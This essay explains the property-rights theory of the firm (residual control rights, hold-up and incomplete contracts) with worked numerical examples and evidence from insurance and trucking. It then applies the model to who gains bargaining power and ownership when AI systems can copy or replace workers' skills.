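# Who holds residual control when AI systems perform most productive work

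## What ownership decides when contracts have gaps

Residual control is the right to decide how to use an asset in any situation that law and contract leave open. In the property-rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from 1983 onwards, owning an asset means holding this right. Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his contribution.

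The theory grew out of questions about mergers and suppliers. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because it separates two ways to get a say in production and a share of what it earns: owning the assets and being hard to replace. Most people who work for a living depend on the second. AI systems able to do most productive work would weaken it, and people's say and share would then depend more on who owns the machines, the models and the companies that run them, and on what that ownership lets the owners decide.

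### The power plant and the coal mine

Grossman and Hart asked why one firm would buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. They concluded that ownership matters because contracts leave things out. Hart (2017) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that they first looked for the answer in authority, since an employer can choose an employee's task. But a contract can also give a buyer some authority, such as the right to order any quantity on an agreed price schedule, without making her the owner of the seller's factory.

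Hart's example is a power plant located next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two owners sign a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years. The plant needs pure coal, but purity is hard to define in advance because coal can contain many impurities. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a high ash content costs the plant more to burn but costs the mine less to produce. The contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine's owner may be within her rights to deliver the dirtier coal.

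An agreement like this, which does not cover every circumstance that may arise, is an incomplete contract. In Hart's view, all actual contracts are more or less incomplete, and lawyers knew this long before economists did. The right to decide what the contract leaves open is the residual control right. In the example, it belongs to the mine's owner, who chooses which coal to dig. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give a shorter case: a publisher wants a second print run that its contract with the printer does not mention, so whoever owns the press decides. They add that ownership is never absolute, and the owner holds only the rights that remain. A firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that secures a loan, and a government can take rights away by force.

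The plant's owner can offer to pay more for low-ash coal. Suppose it saves him $10 a ton and costs the mine $4 a ton more to dig. The switch then creates a surplus of $6 a ton for the two parties to divide, and any extra payment between $4 and $10 leaves both better off. The price depends partly on their outside options, meaning what each would get if the talks failed. If another mine nearby sold low-ash coal for $5 a ton more than the contract price, the plant's owner would never pay an extra $6. But he built next to this mine, and coal from anywhere else may be very expensive to bring in, so the mine's owner can ask for almost the whole $10. Economists call it hold-up when one party has invested and the other uses the resulting dependence to demand a larger share.

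In the original theory, the loss from hold-up occurs before any bargaining begins. A person planning a power plant can foresee that the mine owner will have power over him, so he may decide to build halfway between several mines, even though this raises the cost of transport. The later bargaining goes smoothly and the mine switches to clean coal, so at that stage hold-up only transfers money from one party to the other.

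A better contract could remove part of the problem. The mine's owner might pay the plant's owner in advance to build next door, as compensation for the later hold-up. This works for location because a court can check it. It may not work for the choice of a boiler that burns this particular mine's coal efficiently, and it certainly does not work for the effort someone puts into having ideas. Spending or effort that raises the value of a relationship, but that the parties cannot specify and enforce in a contract, is called non-contractible investment. The whole argument that ownership matters depends on this kind of investment.

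The plant's owner can buy the mine before he builds next door. He then holds the residual control right, so building there becomes safe because he can order low-ash coal and replace the mine's manager if she refuses. But suppose the manager used to own the mine and now works for him. If she thinks of a cheaper way to run it, she needs his permission to try, and he can ask for some of the gains in return. Because she can foresee this, she has less reason to look for improvements. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) makes the general argument that when a contract cannot specify what the parties will do, it has to specify who decides when they disagree, and that this person gets a better deal and a stronger incentive to invest, while the other gets a worse deal and a weaker incentive.

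The theory rests more on the observation that contracts have gaps than on an agreed explanation of why they do. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that fully rational parties could write elaborate procedures of announcements, challenges and fines into a contract, and so would not need ownership as a safeguard. Hart concedes much of this, but replies that he knows of no such contract in practice and concludes that people are less rational than the models assume.

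### Control and income

In everyday speech, an owner both decides about a thing and keeps what it earns, but the theory treats these separately. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, distinguish ownership as residual control from ownership as a claim on an asset's profits, and note that the two often go together but do not have to. They put control first because a firm can get part of another firm's profit by contract, and has to buy the other firm only if it wants to decide what happens there. Fama and Jensen draw a similar line when they describe an organisation's central contracts, which settle who has the claim on what remains after everyone else is paid and, separately, who takes which step in a decision. The rest of the discussion calls the claim on what remains "income rights" and the power to decide what the contracts leave open "residual control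 rights".

A non-voting share is the simplest case of income without control. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of stock, but only holders of Class A and Class B could vote at its 2026 annual meeting, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The company's employee stock plan pays in Class C. An engineer with Class C shares gains when the company does well, but those shares give her no vote on who sits on its board. They also gave her no vote when the board asked shareholders to add 200 million Class C shares to the plan.

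Much larger investors accept similar terms. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, included $32 billion of nonvoting preferred stock, as Fortune (2026) reported from a company filing in April. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to the board, according to court documents that Data Center Dynamics described. These terms may have changed since, but they show that the investors who fund an AI company and will profit from it may not be the people who run it. Investors of this size may still have influence in other ways, for instance as suppliers.

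Grossman and Hart observe that shareholders hold a corporation's residual control rights as a group and delegate them to a board. A shareholder with one voting share in a million has a right to take part in the group's decisions but almost no effect on them.

Control can also change hands while the assets stay where they are. Under an ordinary loan, the borrower runs the business as long as she makes her payments, but if she misses one, the lender may seize what she pledged. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists. These contracts often give the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and leave the founder more control when the firm does well. So who controls a company may depend on its financial condition.

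### Why workers can bargain without owning the firm

On the account so far, an employee seems to have little power because she owns none of the assets. Hart and Moore reduce the owner's power to one right, the right to keep other people away from the asset, so the owner of a machine decides who works on it. An unhappy customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm, but its owner can dismiss one person and keep the rest. Luigi Zingales, an economist and former student of Hart, illustrates this with an airline. A passenger who "fires" United Airlines takes nothing away from its pilots, but a pilot fired by the chief executive loses the aircraft and the organisation around which she built her skills. A pilot, especially an older one, is worth more inside the company than outside it, and the employer's power over her comes from that difference.

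But the airline does not own the pilot's skill and knowledge. Economists call these human capital, and workers take them along when they leave. Hart points out that buying the coal mine would therefore not be worth much if its manager were indispensable, meaning that the mine would be of no use to anyone without her. If the new owner ordered low-ash coal, she could demand an enormous raise. She would have as much hold-up power as an employee as she had when she owned the mine. The purchase pays off because mine managers are, as a rule, "somewhat replaceable".

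Hart illustrates the same point with a lending example from later work with Moore. A project costs $100 and will bring in $120. A manager borrows the $100 and promises to repay it at the end, but halfway through she threatens to leave unless the lender reduces the debt. If the project is worthless without her and the two have equal bargaining power, they split the $120 equally. Her threat raises her share from $20 to $60, even though she owns no property. But a lender who foresees this won't make the loan, so being indispensable can also hurt her. Firms and investors try to limit the threat, for example with clauses that forbid departing employees to work for a competitor, though Hart notes that control over people has limits that control over machines does not.

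Few employees are indispensable in this strict sense, so for most the question is how much it would cost to replace them. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) provides the best evidence. It compares about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms in which nobody did. After a death, the colleagues' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and the increases added up to about €4,241 per firm over five years. The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who had died, and they were larger where few outsiders had the relevant skill. The firms were evidently paying to keep people they could not easily replace, since the colleagues' pay would not have changed if the firms could easily have hired a replacement for the worker who died.

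From these raises, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. Surveys that ask firms about hiring and training usually put the cost at about one month's pay. The estimates from raises depend on a model of how firms set wages, and they cover firms with fewer than 30 employees, where one absence matters a lot, in a period that ended in 2011. The cost would probably be lower at a large company with a dozen people in the same job, but even 65% of a salary is enough to be worth bargaining over.

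In the same model, how much of a high replacement cost the worker captures in pay depends on her outside option, the wage she could get elsewhere. Bloesch, Larsen and Taska (2022), in *Which Workers Earn More at Productive Firms?*, argue that productive firms share their gains only in occupations where a single worker can hold up production. For that, the job has to be a distinct position, the rest of the work has to depend on it, and the worker has to have learned its skills in that position. Someone who does the same task as fifty others, after a week's training, has little leverage. Such workers have relied more on collective agreements and the law, sources of bargaining power that the coal mine example leaves out.

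### When the manager is replaceable

Firms have long had reasons to depend less on individual employees. Hart mentions the economist Raghuram Rajan's suggestion that a start-up becomes a mature company partly by standardising its work until no individual's human capital matters very much. AI could extend that process to jobs that have so far been hard to standardise, because it puts skill into an asset that someone can own.

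Some AI systems that do productive work are already on the market. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's customer base had grown very quickly, in part because of Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and that its general-purpose chatbot was in wide use. Alphabet told its shareholders that spring that it had added "agentic capabilities" across its products, meaning that the AI carries out multi-step tasks as well as answering questions. These products do not yet make the typical employee replaceable, but they make it reasonable to ask who would decide, and who would gain, if AI made nearly every worker replaceable.

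If the plant's owner buys the mine and gives the manager's job to an AI system, no manager can demand a raise for switching to low-ash coal, and the mine is worth more to the owner than before. But he probably did not build the AI system. If he rents it from the company that did, that company decides whatever the rental contract leaves open, and it may become as indispensable to him as the manager was.

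## The property-rights model of the firm, with a worked example

A mine manager who is easy to replace has little bargaining power, and a plant that depends on a single AI supplier has only slightly more. Grossman, Hart and Moore's model can be used to calculate how much each party receives, how much effort each makes beforehand, and how much value is lost under each possible owner. It also identifies cases in which owning an asset is worth nothing to its owner.

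### The order of events

The model has two dates. At the first, the parties decide who owns each asset, and one may pay the other for it. Each then invests separately, for example by learning a skill or building up a team. At the second date they find out what needs doing. They can now write an ordinary contract about it, so they bargain over it and share the proceeds. Grossman and Hart assume that the first contract can settle only the ownership and the payment, not the investments or the later decisions.

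Both sides have the same information, including how much each has invested, though neither could prove this to a judge. Bargaining is therefore costless, and they always agree on the plan that creates the most value, whoever owns the assets. Ownership affects how they divide that value by changing each party's outside option, which is what she would get without a deal. Grossman and Hart assume that each party gets her outside option plus half of the gain from making a deal, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. The equal split is a convenience, and many other ways of dividing the gain lead to similar results.

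This model explains why a merger can do harm, even though a company that buys its supplier could in principle leave everything as it was and step in only where that helps. Grossman and Hart argue that the new owner cannot promise to do this, because no contract can specify in advance when the owner will refrain from using residual control rights. The supplier's manager, like the manager of the coal mine, therefore has less reason to invest.

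### A worker, a partner and a machine

Suppose a worker can train for a job that requires a machine and a partner. If she trains to level x, she and her partner can use the machine to produce goods worth 10x. The training costs her x²/2, so at level x, a little more training costs about x per unit. Each unit adds 10 to the value of the goods, so their combined gain is largest at x = 10, where the cost of further training reaches 10 per unit. They then produce goods worth 100 at a cost of 50, for a net value of 50.

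If the partner owns the machine instead, the worker cannot produce anything without it, and the partner cannot produce anything without her skill. Both outside options are zero, so they split the 10x equally. The worker pays for all of her training but receives only 5x, so she stops at x = 5. Output is 50, the training costs 12.5, and the net value is 37.5. The worker ends up with 12.5 and the partner with 25.

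Suppose the worker owns the machine and could produce 6x on her own. Working with the partner adds 4x, which they split equally, so she receives 8x and the partner receives 2x. She trains to x = 8. They produce 80 at a cost of 32, leaving a net value of 48, of which she keeps 32 and the partner 16.

| Owner of the machine | Worker receives | Training (x) | Output | Cost of training | Net value | Worker's net gain | Partner's gain |
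|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 5x | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Worker | 8x | 8 | 80 | 32 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Ideal level of training | – | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | – | – |

The worker never works alone in this example, but having the option to do so determines how much she trains. Each unit of training adds 10 to what the pair can produce and 6 to what she could produce by herself, and she receives the average of the two. Grossman and Hart derive the same rule more generally, showing that an investor gives equal weight to the outcomes with and without a deal, even though the outcome without one never occurs. All of the lost value comes from training the worker does not do.

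The worker gains 19.5 from owning the machine and the partner loses only 9 by giving it up, so both would be better off if she bought it at any price between those figures. Under the theory, ownership should move to whoever's ownership creates the most total value. But if the worker has no savings and nobody will lend her the money, the machine stays with the partner and 10.5 of value is lost. Hart and Moore explicitly leave such limits on wealth out of their model. When they write that a certain person should own an asset, they mean that this would create the most total value, not that she can afford it or that the resulting shares are fair.

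### Sharing among more than two people

With three or more people, some could strike a deal without the others, so an equal split of the gain is no longer an obvious rule. Hart and Moore instead give each person her Shapley value. If the people enter a room one by one in random order, each arrival can add to the value that those in the room can create with the assets they control. A person's Shapley value is the average amount her arrival adds over all possible orders.

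With two people, this gives the same answer as before. When the worker owns the machine, she adds 6x if she enters first, because she can produce that much alone, and 10x if she enters second, because her partner can produce nothing without her. Her average contribution is 8x.

Hart and Moore's example is set on a luxury yacht. A chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100, which would make a cruise worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. The yacht also needs a skipper, but many people could do that job. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef's skill is worth nothing until all three agree. Each person's share is the average of what he adds across all the orders in which the three could join the deal. The last to join adds the whole 240, and each is last in a third of the orders, so the chef can expect 80. That is less than the cuisine costs to learn, so he does not learn it.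 If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire another skipper. They split the 240 equally, and the chef's 120 covers his cost. The chef would also learn the cuisine if he owned the yacht himself. An employee's effort can therefore depend on which of two other people is his boss.

The machine example gives a similar result if an outsider owns the machine and only gives or refuses permission to use it. The worker then needs two people's consent and receives a third of 10x. She trains only to about 3.3, and the net value drops to 27.8. Hart and Moore conclude that people with no part in production should generally have no control over it, because they take a share without adding anything. Outside shareholders own most large companies, but they supply money, and the model does not cover how the parties pay for their assets.

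### Who should own the machine

When only one person invests, that person should own everything. When both invest, making one the owner encourages that person to invest more and the other to invest less. Suppose the partner can put effort y into finding customers, at a cost of y²/2, and that this adds 20y to what the pair produces. With the machine but without the worker, his effort would bring in 12y. If he owns the machine, he invests 16 and she trains to 5, and the net value is 229.5. If she owns it, she trains to 8 but he invests only 10, and the net value is 198. He should own the machine because the gain from his extra effort exceeds the loss from her reduced training.

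Giving each of them a veto over the machine's use would be worse than either arrangement. Neither could then produce anything alone, so she would train to 5, he would invest 10, and the net value would be 187.5. Hart and Moore prove that no more than one person should hold a veto over an asset, provided that people invest in their own skills rather than in the asset itself.

Grossman and Hart add that owners may also invest too much. Because an owner expects to be in a strong position later, she may gain by spending more than the investment adds in total. If two firms stay separate, both may invest moderately, which can be better than a merger that leaves one investing heavily and the other hardly at all.

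The outcome changes if the partner is indispensable, meaning that the machine is useless to the worker without him. The 6x she could have made alone becomes zero, so she receives 5x and trains to 5 whether or not she owns the machine. Giving the machine to the partner therefore does not reduce her training, and it strengthens any incentive he has to invest. Hart and Moore show that, in general, an indispensable person should own the asset even if he has no investment to make.

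Suppose the skipper can also add 240 to the value of the yacht cruise by spending 100 on learning the history of the islands. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper has to reach agreement with both the chef and the tycoon, so he expects only 80 and doesn't learn. If the skipper owns it, the chef doesn't learn, for the same reason. Both learn only if the tycoon owns it, because each then has to reach agreement with just one person. The tycoon should own the yacht even though he has learned nothing, because nobody can earn anything from it without him.

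Under this rule, an asset goes to someone who already has great bargaining power. If only one company's AI system could run the coal mine, the rule would favour that company as the mine's owner. It would no longer do so once competitors offered equally good systems. If everyone is indispensable, ownership does not matter, because nobody can produce anything until they all agree.

Assets that are useless apart should have a single owner. In another version of the yacht story, the chef and the skipper can use their skills for any customer, the tycoon can also do something worth 240, and the yacht consists of a galley and a hull. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other and keeps 120 of the 240 that his skill adds. The tycoon needs both of them and keeps 80. If the chef owns both parts, he keeps all of his 240, and the tycoon keeps 120 because he now deals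 with only one owner. The skipper still keeps 120, since he could never use the hull without the galley. Single ownership therefore strengthens two people's incentives and weakens no one's. Unrelated assets should have separate owners, because a common owner is one more person to bargain with. Hart and Moore use this to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

The model also applies to employees who own their company together. Suppose that 101 people train to work with the same machine, and that none of them would be hard to replace. If one of them owns it, she keeps the full return on her training and the other hundred each keep half of theirs. If they decide by majority vote, each keeps about 50.5%. Giving everyone a vote therefore hardly changes most people's incentive to train. The shares add up to the same total in both cases, so if one person's training matters far more than everyone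 else's, she should have all the control.

Majority voting works best if the machine is productive only when more than half of a skilled group take part, which is how Hart and Moore explain partnerships and cooperatives. These calculations measure only the incentive to invest. People may want a vote for other reasons, such as to influence how the company treats them.

### Could a contract do the work of ownership?

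These results assume that the parties cannot get the same effect from a contract. Hart explains in his Nobel lecture how hard this assumption is to defend. The contract could omit prices and quantities and give one party the right to make a single, final offer. In the machine example, a worker with this right could offer the partner a tiny sum, which he would accept because the alternative is nothing. She would keep almost all of the 10x and train to the ideal level of 10 without owning anything. But the partner would then have no reason to invest.

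Maskin and Tirole's procedure avoids this drawback. It is designed to reveal a fact that both parties know but no court can check. Suppose a seller's true cost is $6 and her contract pays her more if her cost is higher. She announces her cost, and the buyer can accept the figure or challenge it by naming a lower one. If she announces $10 and he challenges with $6, she immediately pays a large fine to a third party. She then has to decide whether to supply the good at $8, halfway between the two figures. She accepts because her true cost is $6 and she would make a profit at that price. Her acceptance proves that she lied, and the buyer receives the fine.

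If her cost were $10, she would refuse to sell at a loss, and the buyer would pay a fine of the same size for his false challenge. Because both can foresee these outcomes, the seller reports her true cost, the buyer accepts it, and neither pays a fine. A contract can then be based on her true cost and reward her directly for lowering it, so her incentive to do so no longer depends on what she owns.

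Several economists have looked for flaws in the procedure. The third party might collude with one side. The contract could forbid that, and Maskin and Tirole showed that a lottery can replace the third party if at least one side dislikes risk. In 1999 Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, proved that ownership matters again if neither side minds risk, no third party is available and the parties can always renegotiate at the end. Hart considers these assumptions uncomfortably strong. Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued in 2012 that the procedure is fragile because it relies on each side being certain of what the other knows.

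A column on the economics site VoxEU about Hart's prize dismisses such replies as "quibbles". According to the column, the parties only need a way to establish how much the relationship is worth to each of them, and mediators already do this.

The objection is logically strong, but it describes business practice poorly. Hart finds no such procedures in use, and he knows of few contracts that assign bargaining power directly, though that would be much simpler. Some economists attribute this to judges, who might not understand or enforce such terms, but Hart answers that clever judges would have learned to by now.

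His later theory, also developed with Moore, drops the assumption that people are fully rational and starts from their resentment. People tend to accept contract terms they agreed to while they could still choose other partners. They are less forgiving when the other side later uses its discretion against them. A seller who feels cheated may stay within the contract but do slightly worse work, which Hart calls shading. The buyer may therefore prefer a contract that leaves little open, even if it sometimes prevents a useful trade.

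Hart and the economists Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this on students. The good was worth 20 to the buyer and usually cost the seller 10, but occasionally 16. The buyer could offer a fixed price, which competition between sellers pushed down to about 10, or a price range up to 16 and choose a price from it later. The range made trade possible even when the cost was high. Shading cost the seller money, so if sellers had been purely selfish, they would not have shaded and buyers could safely have chosen the range. Many buyers chose the fixed price, however, and earned more with it. Sellers often shaded when the buyer had picked the price himself but rarely when competition had set it, even though the fixed price left them with almost no profit.

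Ownership still matters in this theory, but for somewhat different reasons. Bargaining can fail, so people sometimes have to fall back on what they own. Ownership also affects how much each side feels entitled to, and so how much resentment a deal causes.

Hart and Moore, in a passage quoted by VoxEU, also doubt that non-contractible investments are the only thing that shapes organisations. They admit that if people always bargain their way to the best outcome, it is hard to see why authority or hierarchy inside a firm should matter. In his lecture, Hart claims "only partial success" for the whole project. The idea that ownership affects each party's outside options, and so each party's share, seems more secure than the precise rules about who should own what, because those rules depend on efficient bargaining and on investment being the only thing at stake.

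### Evidence from insurance and trucking

Grossman and Hart applied their model to American insurance, where the asset is a list of clients. Some agents own their list and can move clients to another insurer, while others work from a list the insurer owns. The model implies that agents should own the list where renewals depend on their effort. Car and fire policies are renewed often, and a client who gets poor service may leave, whereas a life insurance policy tends to run for a long time. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of the premiums in property and casualty insurance but about 12% in life insurance. This pattern fits the model, but the two kinds of insurance differ in many other ways that might also explain it.

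A better test needs a change in what contracts can cover. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found one in American trucking. Some drivers own their trucks, and others drive trucks that belong to a carrier, the firm that organises the transport. Drivers who own their trucks have a reason to look after them. A driver who doesn't may drive too fast, which wears out the truck, and then take a long break, and carriers used to have no way to check. But a driver who owns his truck can also refuse the return load the carrier's dispatcher has found and hold out for better terms while he is far from home.

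On-board computers, which spread from the late 1980s, record speed, acceleration and fuel use. With this information, carriers could make drivers drive carefully without making them owners. The computers did not reduce the haggling over return loads. If the theory is right, carriers should therefore have taken over ownership of more trucks, especially for long journeys, where drivers have the most freedom to speed and then rest.

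Baker and Hubbard used US census surveys covering 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had a computer, and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. The surveys did not follow the same trucks, so they compared narrow groups, such as California-based trucks hauling refrigerated food long distances. Driver ownership fell most in the groups where computers spread fastest. A rise of 20 percentage points in computer use, roughly the industry-wide increase, was associated with an 8% fall in the share of owner-drivers, and with a 15% fall for trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base. On these figures, computers account for slightly more than a quarter of the total decline.

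Carriers did not install the computers at random, so something else may have changed in the same groups. The main estimate also uses only 426 of the 3,676 groups, those that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler method applied to all the groups finds an effect close to zero. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to the many groups that started with no owner-drivers, where the share could not fall.

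Two other findings support their explanation. Ownership shifted less for trailers that seldom carry a return load, such as those built for logs, because there is little to bargain over. Trucks with computers also used less fuel than those without, and the difference was larger for trucks driven by carriers' employees than for those driven by their owners, who already had a reason to drive well.

Making drivers' work easier to check was enough to shift ownership of trucks from drivers to firms. The trucks still needed drivers, and the study gives no evidence that drivers had become easier to replace. Technology can therefore move assets from workers to firms without taking over any of the workers' tasks.

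A companion study, *Make versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003), found that the same technology could also shift ownership the other way. It examined whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier between 1987 and 1997. Computers that only recorded driving led more companies to use their own fleets, whose drivers often also unload and sort goods and are harder to supervise. Computers that also reported a truck's location and passed on messages led more companies to hire carriers, which could use the computers to keep their trucks full.

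The 2003 study concludes that gaps in contracts explain part of the pattern and the design of drivers' jobs explains another part. This fits the view of Bengt Holmström, who shared the Nobel prize with Hart. He objects that the property-rights theory does not explain why firms, rather than individuals, own most assets. His explanation is that people who own the assets they work with have very strong incentives to look after them, which can lead them to neglect other tasks. A firm that owns the assets can weaken those incentives and give its employees jobs that combine several tasks.

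## How bargaining changes when AI can replace the worker

An AI system that could drive a truck, not just record how someone else drives it, would change the bargaining because the owner could get the work done without the driver's consent. How much the driver loses, and whether anyone else loses too, depends on where the AI gets its skill.

Suppose again that the partner owns the machine. Without AI, the worker trains to level 5 at a cost of 12.5, the pair produce goods worth 50, and each receives 25. The calculations below add an AI system to this example. They follow from the model's rules, but Grossman, Hart and Moore did not publish them.

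### An AI trained on the worker's know-how

The owner might use records of how the worker does her job to train an AI that reproduces a fraction f of the value of her skill. If she has trained to level x, he can produce 10fx without her, and her staying adds only the remaining 10(1 − f)x. They split that equally, so she receives 5(1 − f)x and stops training at x = 5(1 − f).

If f is 0.8, she trains only to level 1. Output is 10, and the owner takes 9 while she takes 1. Her training costs 0.5, so she ends up with 0.5 instead of 12.5. If the copy is perfect, she would receive nothing however much she trained, so she doesn't train and the AI has no skill to copy.

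The owner also loses, since he had 25 before the AI and now has 9. If the worker expects to be copied, a better copy leaves the owner worse off, and he would gain from a promise never to make one. But once she has trained, he gains by breaking it. If she has trained to level 5, a copy with f = 0.8 lets him keep 45 of the 50 and leaves her 5, less than the 12.5 her training cost. People who learned their trade before anyone expected AI to copy it may now be in her position. A contract could forbid copying, but a court would have to determine whether the AI's skill came from this worker or from somewhere else.

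Workers appear to respond to this incentive. In *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, an essay for the think tank British Progress, Serôdio reports that people hide more of their knowledge when they learn that their employer will use their data to train AI. Hiding a skill differs from never acquiring it, but both leave the owner with less to copy.

The result changes if the worker owns the copy. The machine's owner then needs her consent to use either her or the AI, so even a perfect copy leaves her with 5x and she trains to level 5 as before. Her loss therefore comes from the change in who controls the know-how. Nobody could take it from her while it was only in her head, but the copy makes it alienable, meaning it can pass to another owner.

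### An AI that works without her know-how

Once a firm has copied one generation of workers' know-how, and perhaps pooled it across its sites, the copy's value no longer depends on what the next worker learns. The same is true of an AI that a developer trained elsewhere. Suppose such a system earns the owner a fixed amount R without the worker, after he has paid for it, so that R is now his outside option. If she has trained to x, working with her adds 10x − R, and her half of that is 5x − R/2.

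When R is small, she trains as much as before, because each extra unit of training still brings her 5. The pair still produce 50, but she receives R/2 less. With R = 20, her pay falls from 25 to 15 and the owner's share rises to 35. The owner's ability to use the AI lowers her pay even though he never uses it, and output statistics would show no change.

At R = 25, her pay just covers the cost of her training. Above that, she would lose money by training, so she stops and the AI replaces her. If R is 30, the owner gets 30 from the AI, but the pair would have created 37.5 net of her training costs, so replacing her wastes 7.5. Replacement is wasteful at any R between 25 and 37.5, though the loss shrinks as R rises. If a contract could hold her to the ideal level of training, the pair would create 50 net of training costs, and replacing her would be wasteful at any R below 50.

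No contract can specify the worker's training, just as none can specify the boiler in Hart's power plant, so the owner can't make a payment conditional on it. At R = 30, he would receive 40 if she trained to level 5, and she would lose only 2.5, so a payment of 5 in advance could leave both better off. But she would keep the 5 whether or not she trained, and training would reduce her gain to 2.5. The owner foresees that she wouldn't train, so he offers nothing.

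| AI available to the owner | Training (x) | Output | Worker's pay | Worker's net gain | Owner's gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Copy of her skill, f = 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 6.25 | 3.1 | 18.75 | 21.9 |
| Copy of her skill, f = 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Perfect copy, f = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent AI, R = 20 | 5 | 50 | 15 | 2.5 | 35 | 37.5 |
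| Independent AI, R = 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Independent AI, R = 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Wasteful displacement depends on the assumption that the two sides split the gain from a deal equally. Under another common rule, an outside option affects the division only if it is worth more than half of the output, in which case its holder receives exactly that value. With R = 30, the owner would get 30 and the worker would keep the rest. She would train to level 6, more than before the AI arrived, and keep her job. The harm from copying is a more secure result because it also occurs under this rule, where a copy with f = 0.8 cuts her training from 5 to 2.

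### When nobody's effort depends on ownership

At R = 60, the AI produces more than the pair could even with ideal training, so the worker's training no longer matters and the theory's case for making her the owner disappears. Leaving the machine with the partner wasted 10.5 in the original example, but now it wastes nothing.

The case against owners who take no part in production weakens for the same reason. Hart and Moore objected to such owners because their share discourages the people who do take part. If the AI can run the machine without anybody's help, that share discourages no one. A pension fund, a city or the former worker could own the machine and the AI, and the total would still be 60. The theory then gives no reason to prefer any of them, so who should own the assets is purely a question of distribution.

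Replacing workers is not enough to support that conclusion. The partner's effort y in finding customers added 20y, but he invested only 16 even when he owned the machine, because the worker could bargain for part of the gain. If an AI replaces her completely, he keeps the full 20y and invests 20, the ideal amount. But if a fund that plays no part in the business owns the machine and can refuse to let him use it, he has to share the gain equally and invests only 10, which lowers the net value of his effort from 200 to 150. As long as the effort of managers like him matters and no contract can specify it, taking ownership away from them reduces the value they add.

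The same argument applies to the people who build AI systems. R does not stay at 60 by itself, and a developer who expects someone else to take most of the gain has less reason to raise it. So AI could, at least for a time, remove the efficiency case for ownership by ordinary workers while strengthening the case for ownership by managers and developers. The case for managers and developers would no longer hold if AI did their work too, or if contracts could reward their results directly. It also supports only as much ownership as is needed to motivate their effort, which may be far less than they hold.

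### Why jobs may be hard to replace

All of this assumes that an AI can do the worker's job. Serôdio argues that even an AI better than people at every cognitive task might not replace them, because a job is a bundle of tasks that are more productive together than apart. For instance, an AI may classify medical images better than a radiologist. But the radiologist also talks to patients, makes clinical judgements and trains others, and separating the image work from the rest may cost more than it saves. People also learn from one task how to do the next, and splitting up the tasks stops that learning.

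In some kinds of production, one bad step ruins the result. If the machine requires ten steps and the AI does nine perfectly but fails at the tenth, the goods are worthless and f is zero, not 0.9. The worker can then spend all her time on the tenth step, where she may be worth more than before. Her bargaining position could stay strong, or even improve, until the AI masters that step, and then collapse at once. So even if AI takes over tasks for a long time without hurting wages, that is weak evidence about what will happen to wages once it can do every step.

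Which tasks remain also matters. Serôdio notes that removing the tasks that need little expertise tends to raise wages and reduce the number of jobs, while removing the expert tasks does the opposite. If the AI takes the nine difficult steps and leaves one that anybody could learn in an afternoon, the worker is still necessary, but competition from other people who could easily replace her lowers her pay.

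Scarce computing power could also protect her. Suppose an AI could earn 60 running the machine, but the same computing power would earn 45 in another business. Using it here brings the owner only 15 more, so R is effectively 15 and the worker keeps her job. Serôdio makes this argument in general terms and adds that workers' share of output would still fall. The protection lasts only while computing power is scarce relative to its good uses.

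His most distinctive argument starts from incomplete contracts. Employers cannot fully describe the work in advance, so they pay a wage for the right to direct someone as needs arise. He argues that a cleverer machine would not remove this problem, because part of it is the worker's private information about her own effort and intentions. This explains well why a firm that needs a person would employ her instead of buying each task separately, but it does less to explain why the firm needs a person at all. If an AI does the work, nobody has to find out how hard the worker tried, although firms may still need people to check what the AI did.

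Serôdio is more persuasive on timing. Electricity took about forty years to make factories more productive because they had to change their layout first, and factories themselves took half a century to displace weaving in cottages. Firms may need to change just as much before they can do without employees.

New work may also keep appearing. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, summarises a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the outcome depends on how complex tasks can get. If there is no upper limit, some work always remains that cannot be automated. If the human brain sets a limit, automation eventually covers everything people can do and their share of income collapses. History seems to favour the first version, since new technology has always brought new jobs. But Nottingham also quotes the economist Philip Trammell and the investor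 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argue that new jobs only recombine old basic abilities. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, consists of setting a goal, drafting, reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before AI.

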